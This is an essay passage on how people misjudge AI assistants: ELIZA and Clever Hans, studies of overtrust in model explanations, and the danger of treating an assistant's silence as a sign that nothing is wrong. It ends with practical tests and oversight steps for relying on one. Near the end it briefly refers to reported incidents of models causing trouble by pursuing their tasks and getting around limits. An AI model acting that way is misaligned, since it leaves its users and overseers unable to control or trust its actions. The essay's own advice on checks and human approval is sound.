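In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in what someone typed and reworked the sentence into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the person had been unhappy. Kowalski recounts in *Power Tools* that Weizenbaum was dismayed when colleagues who knew about computers shut themselves in rooms for sessions with it.

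Kowalski compares ELIZA with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's manner as it reached the right number. A psychologist discovered this partly by having people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, which the horse usually got wrong. The horse's audience and ELIZA's users both supplied much of the intelligence they admired.

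People still attribute minds to machines. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have experiences, and 67% thought it had at least some capacity for them. Those who used it more tended to attribute a greater capacity to it. This belief may be a mistake about consciousness, but it doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on wrong answers.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people judged its answers more accurately. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2025), people worked on 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. They got about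 three more right than people usually do without it, but overestimated their scores by about four.

A perfectly reliable system would remove most of this problem, because people would be right to trust its answers. But they could still misread its silence. When a good human assistant books a hotel without comment, the owner can assume the assistant noticed nothing wrong. In the example above, if an assistant asks about the 100 most doubtful orders, only six of the other 900 are flawed, or one in 150. If the assistant never asks, its silence is no evidence that an order is sound, and the risk stays at 30 in 1,000, or one in 33. An owner who reads the system's silence as she would a colleague's will underestimate the risk by a factor of four or five. She may also stop checking her own orders because the system does everything so well.

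In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett warned that we would overestimate how much our tools comprehend and give them authority beyond their competence. He thought this a more likely danger than machines seizing power. The warning still seems right for existing systems, but it fits the uncurious system less well, because no task is beyond its competence. The mistake with that system would be to assume that whatever it has been told to do ought to be done. We would then be letting it settle questions nobody had asked it, such as which conferences are worth attending.

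Brian Cantwell Smith's warning covers that case better. He feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that called for judgment, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would expect only that from one another. Suppose the owner's firm began to rate its staff by tasks completed. A clerk who stopped to ask whether an invoice was fair would look slow beside the assistant, and the firm might lose the only person who raised such questions.

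### Taking the system for less than it is

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that a system that wants nothing can't do much. Kowalski writes that people need to believe the device is doing most of the work, when in fact they are doing it themselves. That was true of ELIZA's users but not of the spanning-tree result, where three experts credited a model with the main ideas.

Another result suggests that a system working to order can do more than repeat what it has read. OpenAI's staff chose a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and tested a general-purpose model on them. The model produced a proof that a central conjecture in geometry was false. The mathematician Arul Shankar said the paper showed that current models could have original and ingenious ideas.

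Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system behind the October results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no ability outside fields where a computer can check the answers. The question was reasonable the day after the release, when OpenAI had said little about its methods. Even if the second reading is correct, someone who had dismissed the system would have been badly wrong about what it could do in mathematics.

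Scientists use these systems for more than routine tasks. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 survey of more than 1,800 scientists who already used ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. Because the survey covered only existing users, the figure doesn't represent scientists in general. Respondents also tended to stay involved after handing over a task.

Dismissing a system can be dangerous as well as wasteful. A manager who thinks of an assistant as an instrument with no will of its own may let it use every account in the firm, assuming it would never want to misuse them. In the incidents Anthropic reported, the models caused trouble by pursuing the tasks they had, and a more capable system would have more ways around an obstacle. A system's access should depend on what it can do, regardless of what, if anything, it wants.

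### What to check before relying on one

A user can test fairly easily whether a system questions faulty orders. She could mix 20 faulty orders in with ordinary ones, such as a booking for a hotel in the wrong month or a bill to a client who has already paid, and stop the system before it acts on any it fails to question. She should run the test once with an instruction to raise doubts and once without. Catching all 20 is encouraging but not conclusive, because a system that misses 14% of such faults would still catch all 20 in about one test in 20.

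She should also check the results against something other than her own instructions. If she ordered the wrong booking, she will find the mistake by comparing the booking with the conference programme, not with her order. A second copy of the same model is a weak check because it is likely to miss the same errors, as people do when they proofread their own letters. If she already has an answer in mind, she should keep it out of the question, or she may get it back, as Clever Hans's questioners did.

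She can have the system prepare any step that can't be undone, such as making a payment, messaging a client or deleting a file, and wait for her approval. She can also ask her bank to cap what the system can spend, because a limit written only in its instructions is easier to get around.

Testing the system won't show her what she has failed to ask. She needs a person for that, perhaps her business partner, to look through its work every month or so and consider which tasks should stop and which questions nobody has asked. She should also repeat the test with faulty orders whenever the maker changes the model, because a new version may do the work better but flag fewer problems with it.
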